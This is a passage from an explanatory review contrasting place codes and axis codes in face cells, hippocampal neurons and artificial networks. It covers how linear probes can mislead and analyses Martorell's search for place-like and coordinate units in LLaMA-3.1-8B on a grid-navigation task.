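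Chang and Tsao ran the same comparison on an artificial network that they had trained to identify 500 people from several viewpoints. The axis hypothesis explained 80 percent of the variance in the responses of the final layer's units, compared with 67.5 percent for the example-based hypothesis, although one might expect each unit to prefer one of the 500 faces. Training on identification can therefore produce axis-like tuning without anyone designing the network to represent the axes.

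### Objects, familiar faces and axes that switch

Researchers extended the formula from faces to other objects by taking **f** from an artificial network trained to classify photographs. These features define a general object space in which every picture has a position. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) report in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* that earlier recordings found a map of this space across the inferotemporal cortex, with the face patches in one quadrant of its two main dimensions. On this account, a face cell has a single preferred axis that points from other objects towards faces, and it encodes pictures of both chairs and faces along that axis.

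She and colleagues asked whether learning a face changes the axis. They recorded responses to 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces and to 36 that the monkeys knew, either from real life or from at least a month of daily pictures and videos. For each cell, they estimated one axis from most of the unfamiliar faces, a second from the 36 familiar faces, and a third, as a control, from 36 unfamiliar faces set aside for this. In AM and in a face patch in the perirhinal cortex, a region important for visual memory, the familiar-face axis differed more from the first axis than the control axis did.

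In AM, the axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces were similar at first and began to diverge about 105 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A decoder fitted to unfamiliar faces recovered the features of familiar faces well from the early responses but poorly from the late ones. She et al. conclude that the same cells can represent both what the monkey sees and, a little later, what it remembers.

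A general weakening of responses to familiar faces could not have produced this result, because the faces that used to excite a cell most would still have done so. Instead, the strongest responses were often to familiar faces near the middle of the old axis. Low-contrast pictures, which should weaken responses without changing their ranking, did not shift the axis.

Shi and colleagues found a larger change that did not depend on familiarity. They showed monkeys 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects and estimated two preferred axes for each face cell, one from each set. The axes estimated from objects mostly pointed towards the part of object space where faces lie, while those estimated from faces pointed in many directions. Neither axis could predict a cell's responses to the other set of pictures.

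When Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis in 20-millisecond windows, they found that face cells at first used the same axis for faces as for other objects, from about 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared. Then, in less than 20 milliseconds, the population switched to a different axis for faces. In the two main dimensions of object space, the axis for faces reversed direction in 62 percent of the cells in one of the middle patches, and the cells began to respond to finer differences between faces. Pictures of other objects caused no switch. They interpret the early responses as detecting a face and the late ones as distinguishing one face from another.

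Shi and colleagues checked whether the two axes differed only because a linear fit to objects extrapolates poorly to faces. They estimated both axes for units from the artificial network, which have a single axis by construction, and the two estimates agreed.

The formula can still describe a face cell at any one moment, but these findings show that the cell's preferred axis, **c**, depends on the time since the picture appeared and on what the picture shows. Chang and Tsao decoded faces from responses between 50 and 300 milliseconds, a window that includes activity from before and after the switch. A decoder fitted under one set of conditions can fail under another, much as a decoder fitted to place cells fails after they remap.

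### Axes and regions in the human brain

Researchers can make similar recordings in people who have electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. For *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* (2026), Cao, Zhang and colleagues showed 14 neurosurgical patients 500 photographs of objects in 50 categories. In the fusiform gyrus, part of the ventral temporal cortex on the underside of the brain, just over 40 percent of the channels that responded to pictures followed an axis of visual features. Many of these axes ran from natural to artificial objects or from animate to inanimate ones. Axis coding was no more common than expected by chance in the amygdala and the back of the hippocampus, and only eight channels showed it at the front of the hippocampus.

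Each channel measured the combined activity of many neurons near an electrode, so these results do not show that single neurons in the human ventral temporal cortex use axis coding. Neurons with bell-shaped tuning could produce a ramp in the combined signal if more of them preferred one end of the axis than the other.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theta synchronization coordinates ventral temporal and medial temporal coding of human face familiarity*, used photographs of 50 celebrities and again found channels in the fusiform gyrus that followed an axis. The responses fitted the axis about equally well whether or not the patient recognised the celebrity, with average correlations of 0.40 and 0.38. This differs from what She and colleagues found in monkeys. The difference may be between species, but it may also come from the recording method, because a combined signal could hide axes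 that rotate in different directions in different cells.

In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) arranged 500 photographs on a two-dimensional map, with visually similar pictures close together. Of the 874 single neurons they recorded in these two brain areas, 89 fired more than chance would predict for pictures in a particular region of the map, which Cao and colleagues call *region-based coding*. Only 3.2 percent of the neurons showed axis coding, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance.

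Region-based coding resembles a place code because each neuron responds to a limited part of a space and different neurons cover different parts. Each neuron's region took up about 2 to 10 percent of the map, and the regions of all 89 neurons together covered 63 percent. On average a region contained about 22 pictures from five or six categories, so these neurons were not responding to single stored examples or simply to categories of object. For example, a neuron that responded to chairs also responded to a picture of an indoor scene with apples in it, which lay among the pictures of chairs on the map.

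The resemblance to place cells has limits. Distances in a room can be measured directly, but the experimenters had to construct the map of pictures. Their main method, t-SNE, keeps similar pictures together but distorts larger distances, so the size and outline of a region on the map have no fixed meaning. Other methods gave similar results, which suggests that the regions are not an artefact of t-SNE. The pictures also sampled the space in clusters, whereas a rat can pass through every point between two corners of a box. This makes it harder to tell whether a neuron's response falls off smoothly at the edge of its region.

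### Is there an axis code for physical position?

There is little evidence that neurons represent an animal's own location by axis coding, compared with the evidence for place cells. The closest candidates are neurons whose firing rate ramps along a track. In 2022 Sarah Tennant, Matthew Nolan and their colleagues reported such neurons in the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring areas of mice that had learned where to stop on a virtual track for a reward. The firing rate of a typical ramping neuron rose or fell steadily as the mouse approached the reward location, then jumped or changed slope there.

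A straight line can therefore describe such a neuron along one stretch of the track but not along the whole track. On a track, the animal's position also varies with its distance from the reward, so a ramp may follow either. The flatness test also can't be done there, because a track has no direction at right angles to the animal's path.

A stronger demonstration would need an open floor. The firing rate of an axis-coding neuron for position might rise by the same amount with each metre the animal moved east and stay constant as it moved north or south. The experimenter would also have to add or move walls to rule out a boundary cell, which can produce a similar map.

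Brainstem neurons that hold the eyes in place follow eye position in this way, firing at rates that rise roughly linearly as the eye turns in one direction. Comparable evidence is lacking for neurons that follow an animal's location in a room.

Simulations by Chang and Tsao suggest one reason why the brain might treat rooms and faces differently. They trained a simple network to pick out one face among 200, using 200 input units that measured either distance from a stored face or position along an axis. With few dimensions, the distance units gave fewer errors, but above six dimensions the two kinds performed about equally well. This is because the network had to separate the right face from the others with a linear boundary. In a plane, no straight line can separate a point from others all around it, but a circle can. With many dimensions, a linear boundary is usually enough.

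When the network had only ten input units, or when its inputs were very noisy, the axis units did better in spaces with more than three dimensions. A room's floor has only two, which would favour place-like units for recognising a particular spot. But animals also need to work out directions and distances, which the simulations did not test.

### Other meanings of "axis"

Some neurons described with the word "axis" do not use axis coding. In 2017 Jacob Olson, Kanyanat Tongprasearth and Douglas Nitz reported neurons in the rat subiculum that map the animal's "axis of travel", meaning the line along which it moves. Such a neuron might fire when the rat runs north or south along a path and fire less when it runs east or west. As the rat's heading θ turns through a full circle, the firing rate peaks twice, roughly like cos 2(θ − θ₀), where θ₀ is one of the preferred directions. A neuron that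 used axis coding for the direction of movement would instead follow cos(θ − θ₀), firing most when the rat ran north and least when it ran south. Neither neuron's rate would indicate where in the room the rat was.

In artificial networks, a preferred axis is also easy to confuse with a feature's direction. A preferred axis is a direction in the space of the represented quantity, such as face space or the floor of a room, and describes how one unit responds. A feature's direction is in activation space and describes how the activations of many units change together. In the 5×5 grid example, a unit's preferred axis might run diagonally across the squares, while the feature for the agent's column is a direction in the model's activation space, which has several thousand dimensions.

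## How the two codes differ, and why a decoder can confuse them

Writing the two codes as formulas makes it possible to compare them exactly. Let **x** be a position, such as a column and a row. *A Bionic Spatial Cognition Model and Method for Robots* writes the response of place unit *i* as

$$r_i(\mathbf{x}) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert \mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2}{\delta^2}\right)$$

Here **x**ᵢ is the centre of the unit's place field and δ sets the width of the field. The response is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of δ, and less than 0.02 at twice that distance. The response of axis unit *i* is

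$$r_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{c}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i$$

This is the formula for face cells, with position in place of facial features and *b*ᵢ in place of *c*₀. Setting **c**ᵢ to (1, 0) and *b*ᵢ to 0 gives the x unit from the 5×5 grid. The one-square units are place units with very narrow fields. The grid arithmetic below comes from these formulas, not from a published source.

Place fields can also be very wide. If δ is much larger than the room, and positions are distances from the room's centre, the place formula is approximately

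$$r_i(\mathbf{x}) \approx 1 - \frac{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert\mathbf{x}_i\rVert^2}{\delta^2} + \frac{2\,\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\delta^2}$$

The last term is the response of an axis unit whose preferred axis points from the centre of the room towards the centre of the field. The ‖**x**‖² term adds a shallow dome that is the same for every unit, so subtracting one unit's response from another's removes it. A population with very wide place fields is therefore almost an axis code, and many real populations may fall between the two codes.

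### What each code costs

The 5×5 grid needs 25 one-square units or two coordinate units, and a 10×10×10 space needs 1,000 one-location units or three coordinate units. In general, a space with *n* steps along each of *d* dimensions needs *n*ᵈ one-location units or *d* coordinate units.

A place code needs many units, even compared with other codes whose units are only on or off. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) point out in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* that *N* such units can mark at most *N* locations if each location has its own units, but up to 2ᴺ if each location has its own combination. Five units have 32 combinations, enough for 25 squares. But a linear decoder usually can't tell from such a combination whether the animal is at a particular location.

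Wide, overlapping fields also reduce the number of place units needed. Without noise, three place units whose centres do not lie on one line determine any position on a floor, because each response gives the distance to one centre. With noise, the steepness of the tuning curves also matters. Fisher information measures how well a population's responses distinguish a position from its close neighbours. When every unit has the same independent noise, this information equals the sum of the squared slopes of the tuning curves, as Kriegeskorte and Wei explain.

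This gives a rough comparison of equally large populations. Suppose ten place units or ten axis units cover a track ten field-widths long. A place unit's response rises to its maximum over about one field-width, while an axis unit's rises over the whole track, so the place unit's slope is about ten times as large and its squared slope about 100 times. But only about one place unit is active at any point, while all ten axis units contribute everywhere, so the place code's total squared slope is only about ten times as large. Covering a square floor of the same length takes 100 place units, and the total for 100 axis units is about the same as for the one active place unit. In three dimensions, each population has 1,000 units, and the axis code's total is about ten times as large as the place code's. The estimate ignores constant factors, but it fits a result that Kriegeskorte and Wei describe,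 in which narrowing bell-shaped fields increases Fisher information on a line and leaves it unchanged on a plane.

The codes also differ in how they are updated after a move. Dorrell and Whittington note that in a place code, the active cell and the step together determine which cell should be active next. On the grid, this requires a separate link for each of the 80 possible moves between neighbouring squares. In an axis code, a step to the right adds 1 to x wherever the agent is. This suits a residual stream, because a layer can add the same vector for every step to the right. If each unit instead represented one square, the layer would have to add a different vector for each starting square.

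### What a weighted sum can compute

The next layer of a network, or a neuron downstream, starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs. In *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, Salinas (2006) therefore asks which functions of the stimulus can be built from weighted sums of tuning curves.

A weighted sum of one-square units can produce any function of the agent's location if each unit's weight equals the function's value at that unit's square. The function could be the column number, whether the agent is on the border, or 25 arbitrary numbers, one for each square. *Grid Cells, Place Cells, and Geodesic Generalization for Spatial Reinforcement Learning* applies this idea to value functions, which give the reward an animal can expect from each location, and considers both place cells and grid cells as building blocks.

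A weighted sum of the x unit and the y unit has the form *w*₀ + *w*₁x + *w*₂y, so there are three numbers to choose instead of 25. The sum can give the column, the row or the position along a diagonal, but not the distance from the centre or whether the agent is on the border. Applying a threshold to the sum helps only a little, because a threshold divides the grid along a straight line, and a straight line can separate a single square from all the others only if that square is a corner.

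A weighted sum of two objects' place codes can't compute every function of their positions. Suppose the network has 25 units for the agent's square and another 25 for the goal's. A weighted sum can give the goal's column minus the agent's column, as it could with coordinate units, but it can't indicate whether the agent and the goal are on the same square. For any two squares A and B, the output would have to be 1 when both objects are at A or both are at B, and 0 when one is at A and the other at B. The two matching cases together use the same four weights as the two non-matching cases, so their outputs must add up to the same total, but the required totals are 2 and 0. To detect a match, the network needs a nonlinear step, or 625 units that each respond to one pair of squares.

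Salinas used simulations to find the best sets of two, four and eight tuning curves for producing different families of downstream responses. The best tuning curves had peaks when the required responses rose and fell with the stimulus, and only rose or only fell when the required responses did the same. Changing only how often each stimulus appeared never produced steadily rising or falling curves. In an example based on binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' images that indicates depth, the best set included both types of curve, which recordings from the visual area V4 also show.

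If this carries over to artificial networks, the task should influence which code a network learns. Choosing between LEFT and RIGHT on an empty grid depends only on whether the goal's column is higher or lower than the agent's, which favours coordinates. Remembering a different reward for each square would favour place units. Salinas assumes that the units are noisy and that there are fewer of them than responses they must produce, so the model supports this only as a hypothesis for language models.

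### Why a linear probe can find x in a place code

Because weighted sums of place units can produce any function of location, they can also produce x. Suppose five place units have their centres at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line. To keep the arithmetic exact, let each have a triangular field, with a response of 1 at the centre that falls to 0 at a distance of 1. At position 2.3, unit 2 responds at 0.7, unit 3 at 0.3, and the others not at all. Weighting each response by the unit's centre gives 2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.3. The same weights work at every position from 1 to 5:

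$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} i\,r_i(x) = x \qquad (1 \le x \le 5)$$

A linear probe could learn these weights and reach an R² of 1, although no unit's response is a linear function of x. A probe's high accuracy therefore does not show that the network uses an axis code. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, the character-count probe was accurate even though the counts lay along a curve.

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) examined 1,620 cases in arithmetic tasks, and linear probes succeeded in 89 percent of them. Different probes often used overlapping parts of activation space, partly because related quantities depend on the same digits.

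Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a probe can find position in a network that has learned nothing about it. They passed positions on a square through 256 fixed random waves and then through an untrained two-layer network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered both coordinates almost perfectly, even though the square had become a saddle-shaped surface in activation space. The probe read position from two directions and was unaffected by the curvature in the others.

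To detect this, they also used a linear function to predict activations from position, and measured how much of the variation it explained. With 1,024 units, the fraction was about 0.2 for the untrained network. It rose to 0.99 when they trained the network to report the position and penalised large weights, but only to 0.78 without the penalty. The ordinary probe scored 1.00 with and without the penalty.

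The reverse test separates the two codes on the grid. Coordinate units score 1, because x and y determine their activations exactly. One-square units vary equally in 24 dimensions, and a linear function of x and y can account for only two of these, so they score 2/24, or 0.08. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend comparing a score with the highest score possible for the same number of dimensions. For one-square units this maximum is also 2/24, so their adjusted score is 1, the same as for coordinate units.

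Kutluozen and colleagues generated scenes with four people and two animals, then probed DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels, for the 12 coordinates of their positions. The ordinary probes reached an average R² of 0.88, but the reverse score was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for the same network with random weights. Some of the gap is expected because the scenes also varied in people's skin colour and the directions they faced. The researchers also warn that a quantity represented faithfully along a curve will score low. A low score is evidence against an axis code for the chosen quantities, but not evidence for a place code.

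### Testing a probe outside its training range

The probe for the five triangular fields fails beyond the last centre. At 5.5 only unit 5 is active, at half strength, so the probe gives 2.5. At 6 no unit is active and it gives 0. A probe on an axis unit would give 5.5 and 6. Training a probe without one end of the range and then testing it there can therefore distinguish codes that look alike inside the range. On the grid, a probe trained on columns 1 to 4 has no data to learn the weights of the one-square units in column 5 from.

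The test has limits because a real axis unit's activity may stop rising at some point. Extrapolation also helps only if the quantity being predicted keeps changing at the same rate. A decoder reading coordinate units would extrapolate the column number correctly, but not the reward in a room where only the middle is rewarding.

A probe can also fail within the range when the context changes. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe to distinguish column 2 from column 3 using only row 1, then tests it in row 4. With coordinate units, the step between the columns has the same direction in both rows. With one-square units, different units are active in the two rows, so the steps are at right angles. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the error of a probe that is moved to a new context in this way:

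$$P_{\text{error}} \approx \Phi\left(-\frac{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

Here **u** is the step between the two columns in the new row, σ is the spread of the activations along the probe's direction, and α is the cosine of the angle between the steps in the two rows. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For coordinate units α is 1, and the error is small if the step is large compared with the spread. For one-square units α is 0, so the error rate is 50 percent, the same as guessing. Wider place fields would overlap between nearby rows, so the probe would work better in nearby rows than in distant ones.

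*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a curved manifold in a language model's activations where position corresponds to the mean of a bell-shaped distribution, with means from 300 to 700. Probes trained at one mean worked at nearby means and gradually became less accurate at more distant ones. Averaging the probes for 300 and 400 gave a usable probe for 350 without further training. No single direction worked along the whole curve, but the direction that worked changed smoothly enough for an experimenter to follow it. Overlapping place units could produce this smooth change, but so could a curved code without place-like units.

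### Why a search for place units can find coordinates

The opposite mistake can occur when researchers test units one square at a time. Suppose the agent is equally often on each of the 25 squares, and a unit's activation is exactly x. For any unit with activation *f*, the correlation with "the agent is on square *s*" is

$$\rho = \frac{f(s)-\bar{f}}{\sigma_f}\sqrt{\frac{1/25}{24/25}} = \frac{f(s)-\bar{f}}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{24}}$$

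where *f̄* is the unit's average activation and σ_f its standard deviation across the grid. The x unit has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of √2. For a square in column 5, the correlation is (5 − 3)/√2 × 1/√24, or 0.29. It is 0.14 in column 4, 0 in column 3, and negative in columns 1 and 2. A unit whose activation is x + y has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, so its correlation with the corner at (5, 5) is (10 − 6)/2 × 1/√24, or 0.41.

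These correlations are large enough to pass strict statistical tests. Martorell searched for place cells in LLaMA-3.1-8B by testing every unit against every square, and corrected the significance threshold for the number of tests. The model has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, so there were about 3.3 million tests for each way of describing the grid. If the agent were on every square equally often and there were no noise, the x unit would pass the test for a square in column 5 after about 370 recorded steps, and the x + y unit would pass the test for its corner after about 180. Martorell ran 50 trials of 3 to 10 steps for each description, for a total of 150 to 500 steps. A significant correlation with one square is therefore weak evidence for a place unit, especially at a corner.

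Correlation is symmetric, so a unit that responds only at one square in column 5 also has a correlation of 0.29 with x. Comparing how well each description fits the unit's whole map avoids both mistakes. For the x unit, x explains all the variation in the map and the best single square explains 8 percent. For the one-square unit, these figures are reversed. The pattern across a population also helps distinguish the codes, because coordinate units are mistaken for place units at the edges and corners of the grid. A unit that responds to x, y or any combination of the two never correlates with the central square.

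### Rotating the population

The tuning of single units depends on which directions in activation space count as units. If an axis code's responses are **r** = **Cx** + **b**, then rotating activation space with a matrix **Q** gives

$$\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{r} = (\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{C})\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{b}$$

Each new unit is still a linear function of position, so the population is still an axis code. The units' preferred axes have changed, as when the x and y units became diagonal units.

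A rotation destroys the bumps of a place code. Take four locations with one unit each, and rotate the population with

$$\mathbf{Q} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

At the first location, all four new units respond at ½. At each of the other locations, two respond at ½ and two at −½. No unit has a preferred location any more, but the four population vectors are still equally far apart. Half the sum of the four responses is 1 at the first location and 0 at the others. Dorrell and Whittington note that a linear decoder can still recover each location from a rotated place code. Salinas's model allows the same freedom to mix tuning curves.

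In the brain, firing rates can't be negative, which limits this freedom and rules out the rotated units above. Dorrell and Whittington describe an analysis by Sengupta and colleagues of a population that should respond more similarly to positions that are closer together. With non-negative rates and unlimited neurons, place cells are the best solution. Rotating those cells would not change these similarities, so the constraint on negative rates is needed to favour cells with separate fields.

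The residual stream of a transformer has no such constraint and no privileged basis, so a place code there could have any orientation. After a random rotation of the 25 one-square units, each coordinate would vary irregularly across the grid, and its correlation with x or with any particular square would typically be around 0.2, positive or negative. A place code could therefore exist in the residual stream even if no coordinate corresponds to a single square.

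An axis code is easier to find because every coordinate it affects changes linearly with position. But hundreds of coordinates that track x may all reflect one direction rather than separate representations of x. In a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, a single direction for x could give every coordinate a small slope.

Inside an MLP, though, rotating the inputs to the nonlinear function would generally change what the layer computes, so the shape of a unit's tuning curve is part of the mechanism.

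### Turning one code into the other

That nonlinear function also allows a network to build place units from coordinates. The simplest is the rectifier, relu(*z*), which returns *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Applied to x − 1, it gives a ramp that starts at 1. Three such ramps make a bump:

$$h(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x-1) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x-2) + \mathrm{relu}(x-3)$$

Every term is 0 up to x = 1. The first ramp rises from there to 1 at x = 2, where the second ramp starts and changes the slope of the sum from +1 to −1. The sum returns to 0 at x = 3, where the third ramp starts and keeps it at 0. *Introduction to Engineering Mathematics and Analysis* (2023) gives the same construction with a different scale. In an MLP, the ramps would be the rectified units, and the bump they add up to would be a direction in the layer's output.

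*On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) treats ramps and triangular bumps as two bases for the same set of functions and gives the matrix that converts between them. A decoder that can take any weighted sum of all the units therefore can't distinguish a full set of ramps that start at different points from a full set of bumps. A strict axis code can't be converted into bumps this way, because its units are straight lines with no starting points, and a weighted sum of straight lines is always straight.

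A bump on a plane needs more layers. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks from the Hierarchical Basis Perspective* (2021) explains that one hidden layer of rectified units can't exactly produce a triangular bump that is confined to one area of a plane, but two layers can. Each rectified unit in the first layer creates a crease along an endless straight line, and adding finitely many units can't remove all these creases outside the area. A second layer can combine a bump in x with a bump in y:

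$$\mathrm{relu}\big(h(x) + h(y) - 1\big)$$

This is 1 at (2, 2) and 0 everywhere else on the grid, because the sum exceeds 1 only where both bumps are active.

On the 5×5 grid, one hidden layer is enough to turn two coordinates into 25 one-square outputs, because the agent is never between squares. The number *t* = x + 5y is different for each square, so *t* alone identifies the agent's position. Three ramps in *t* can pick out any one square. For the central square, where *t* is 18, the ramps start at 17, 18 and 19. On a continuous floor, the same output would be active along a whole stripe. A place-like map from a small grid could come from such a stripe, and testing positions between the squares would reveal it.

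The brain may make a similar conversion from grid cells to place cells. *From grid cells to place cells with realistic field sizes* models each place cell as taking a weighted sum of grid-cell responses and firing where the sum exceeds a threshold. The weights must keep the sum above the threshold throughout the place field and below it everywhere else.

A weighted sum is enough to get coordinates from a place code, without a nonlinear step. A network could therefore carry x and y in its residual stream, form place units inside an MLP, and write coordinates back into the stream. Anyone claiming that a network uses one of the codes therefore has to specify which part of the network uses it.

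### Tests that separate the codes

Measuring a unit's response at every position shows the shape of its tuning, and the flatness test used on face cells distinguishes a ramp from one side of a bump. Both tests apply to one unit or direction at a time, so in the residual stream the result depends on which directions the researcher chooses.

The number of dimensions does not depend on that choice. After subtracting the average activation, 25 units that each respond to one square span 24 dimensions, while an axis code for the grid spans two. Wide place fields reduce the difference. Kriegeskorte and Wei show that when neurons are narrowly tuned to the orientation of an edge, the population's responses spread over many dimensions, and edges 30 degrees apart can be as distinct as edges 90 degrees apart. With wide tuning, the responses lie close to a circle in two dimensions.

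Only an intervention can show whether the network uses the code. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, adds a step between an accurate probe and a successful intervention. This step, called strong decodability, requires the same probe to remain accurate after the experimenter changes the part of the input that determines the quantity.

An intervention can also distinguish the codes if it is tried from several positions. Suppose an experimenter subtracts the activations for column 4 from those for column 5 in the same row, then adds the difference when the agent is in column 2. With coordinate units, the result is the normal activity for column 3. With one-square units, the unit for column 2 stays on, the unit for column 5 switches on, and the unit for column 4 goes to −1, a pattern that matches no position. Silencing the x unit in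 a model that relied on coordinates would cause trouble with columns everywhere on the grid, while silencing a one-square unit would affect only one location.

| Test | Place code | Axis code | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning shape | The response peaks at one location and falls off around it | The response changes at a constant rate | A field at the edge of the tested area looks like a ramp |
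| Flatness at right angles to the ramp | The response falls away from the field | The response stays the same | A boundary cell is also flat along its wall |
| Number of dimensions | Many, if the fields are narrow: 24 for 25 squares | At most one per dimension of the space: 2 for the grid | Wide place fields need few dimensions, and other features can add some |
| Intervention: add the same step from different positions | It works only near the position where the step was measured | It shifts the position equally from everywhere | The change may disturb other features, or other units may compensate |

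## A direct test of both codes in a language model's grid world

Martorell searched LLaMA-3.1-8B for units tied to single squares of the grid and for units that follow the agent's x or y coordinate. The search for single-square units was inspired by O'Keefe's place cells. Martorell found coordinate units but no single-square units, and concluded that, unlike animals, the model does not represent position by specific locations. Martorell does not cite the work on face cells, so the study's alternative to a place code is a pair of coordinates rather than a population of units with many preferred axes.

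### One grid, six descriptions

Each trial puts the goal on a random square and the agent at least two steps away. The agent has ten moves to reach the goal. A move is correct if it reduces the number of rows plus columns between the agent and the goal.

Martorell described the grid in six formats. Two give coordinates, one in JSON (a format for structured data) and the other in chess notation. Two lay out the grid in the text, using either symbols or words, and two describe it in prose, by rows or by columns.

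Format strongly affected performance. In 100 trials per format, LLaMA-3.1-8B reached the goal 66 percent of the time with JSON, which stated coordinates. Among the formats that didn't, it did best with the symbol grid, at 30 percent, and stayed below 20 percent with the word grid and the description by columns. Chance was about 10 percent. Other models show a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash solved 80 to 86 percent of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but 16 to 34 percent when the prompt contained a drawing of the maze.

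A LLaMA model with 90 billion parameters reached the goal in 98 percent of trials with JSON. Martorell examined the 8-billion-parameter model because it was the smallest to beat chance in every format and because the larger ones needed too much memory and computing power.

To analyze activations, Martorell ran 50 new trials per format. At every layer and in every format, regressions on all 4,096 of the layer's activations, averaged over the prompt, predicted the squares of the agent and the goal better than regressions on shuffled labels. But a regression fitted to one format did much worse on another, though the drop was smaller between similar formats such as JSON and chess notation. Most of the information about position therefore depended on the format, and Martorell then looked for single units whose relation to position stayed the same across formats.

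### One regression per unit

The single-unit tests used activations at the first token of the model's decision. For each unit and square, Martorell fitted a linear regression that predicts from the unit's activation whether the agent is on that square (1) or not (0). Other regressions predicted the agent's x coordinate, its y coordinate, or whether it was on the border.

At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 6,500 of the model's 131,072 units would pass each test by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. A unit needed a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ to pass the test for x, y or the border. The limit for squares was about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, because there were 25 times as many tests.

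Martorell counted only units that passed in all six formats, because a unit that responds to the text "D2" would look like a perfect place cell in chess notation without representing a location. To find out how many units would pass all six by chance, Martorell shuffled the numbering of the units within each layer, separately for each format, and counted again. The real counts for x, y and the border were well above the shuffled ones.

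| What the unit's activation predicts | Units that pass in all six formats | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is on one particular square | 0 | – |
| The agent's x coordinate | 448 | Intermediate and deeper layers |
| The agent's y coordinate | 258 | The earliest layers |
| The agent is on the border | 373 | About layers 8 to 18 |

Within a single format, hundreds to thousands of units per layer correlated with particular squares. Martorell suspects that most of these correlations only reflected the input text, since similar prompts produce similar activations.

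Each count in the table is at most 0.3 percent of the model's units. The counts may also include the same residual stream coordinate several times, because a coordinate that follows x at layer 15 will often still follow x at layer 16, where it counts as another unit.

Martorell compares the border units to boundary cells. The comparison is loose because this test used the same label, 1, for all 16 outer squares and did not distinguish which edge the agent was at.

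### Silencing the units

Martorell also searched for units that predict whether the model's chosen move is correct, and found 286 that do so in all six formats, compared with 12 after shuffling. Most of the 286 were in layers 12 to 22. As a group, the 286 units were more active on 200 questions about spatial scenes than on 200 other questions. The position units showed no such difference.

To test whether the model needs these units, Martorell silenced them by setting them to zero while it navigated with the JSON format. The intact model succeeded in 59 percent of 100 trials. It succeeded in 55 percent of 100 trials with the action-correctness units silenced, and in 62 percent of 50 trials with the position units silenced. When Martorell silenced every unit that tracked correctness in JSON, 59.7 percent of all units, the model could no longer give coherent answers.

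Martorell infers that the format-independent units play a minor part in how the model handles space, and that units specific to each format are enough for this task. On this view, spatial information is spread across many units that also serve other purposes, so removing it would damage the model's output in general.

The results support a weaker conclusion because, with so few trials, the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of silencing the position units runs from a loss of about 14 percentage points to a gain of about 20. The intact model scored 66 percent with JSON in the first experiment and 59 percent in this one. Reliably detecting a 10-point drop would take nearly 400 trials per condition.

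The coordinates also remained in the prompt, where attention could read them again. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a similar problem in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They replaced activations with those from a prompt in which the agent or the goal was on another square. This changed the model's choice of action only when they did it at all layers at once. If position is available in so many places, the effect of silencing a few hundred units is weak evidence about which code the model uses.

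### Would real place cells pass?

Place cells remap when a rat enters a new room. If a new format is like a new room for the model, real place cells would probably fail the six-format test. Suppose all 131,072 units were perfect place cells, each responding to one of the 25 squares, chosen at random in each format. The chance that a unit responds to the same square in all six formats is 1 in 25⁵, or about 1 in 10 million, so the expected number of units that pass is about 0.01.

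A new format may not be like a new room, though, because the grid, the goal and the four moves stay the same and only the description changes. It is more like when O'Keefe and Conway removed some of the cues around their maze, and many of their units kept their fields. A place code for the grid itself, independent of the wording, should have survived the change of format, so the fact that no units passed is some evidence against such a code. It is not evidence against a separate place code for each format, which is what remapping would look like here.

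The test was also looser for coordinate units. Martorell's rule uses only the p-values, not the direction of the slope, so a unit whose activation rises with x in one format and falls with x in another still counts as an x unit. A unit whose preferred square moves between formats, however, is left unclassified.

### The stricter threshold and the rarity of each square

An obvious suspicion is that the one-square units failed because their significance threshold was 25 times stricter. The arithmetic shows that this matters little. With *n* recorded steps, the correlation a unit needs is

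$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n-2+t^2}}$$

where *t* is the critical value of the test statistic. At 300 steps, a plausible total for one format, *t* is about 5.2 for x and 5.8 for a square, so the unit needs a correlation of 0.29 with x or 0.32 with a square. A clean one-square unit, with a correlation of 1, would pass either way.

A bigger handicap is that the agent is on any given square only about 12 times in 300 steps. Let σ be the standard deviation of a unit's activation due to everything except the agent's position. To reach 0.32, a one-square unit must respond 1.7σ more strongly on its square than elsewhere. Even with the threshold for x, it would need 1.5σ. A coordinate unit passes if its activation changes by only 0.85σ from one side of the grid to the other. A unit for a square visited only four times would need almost 3σ.

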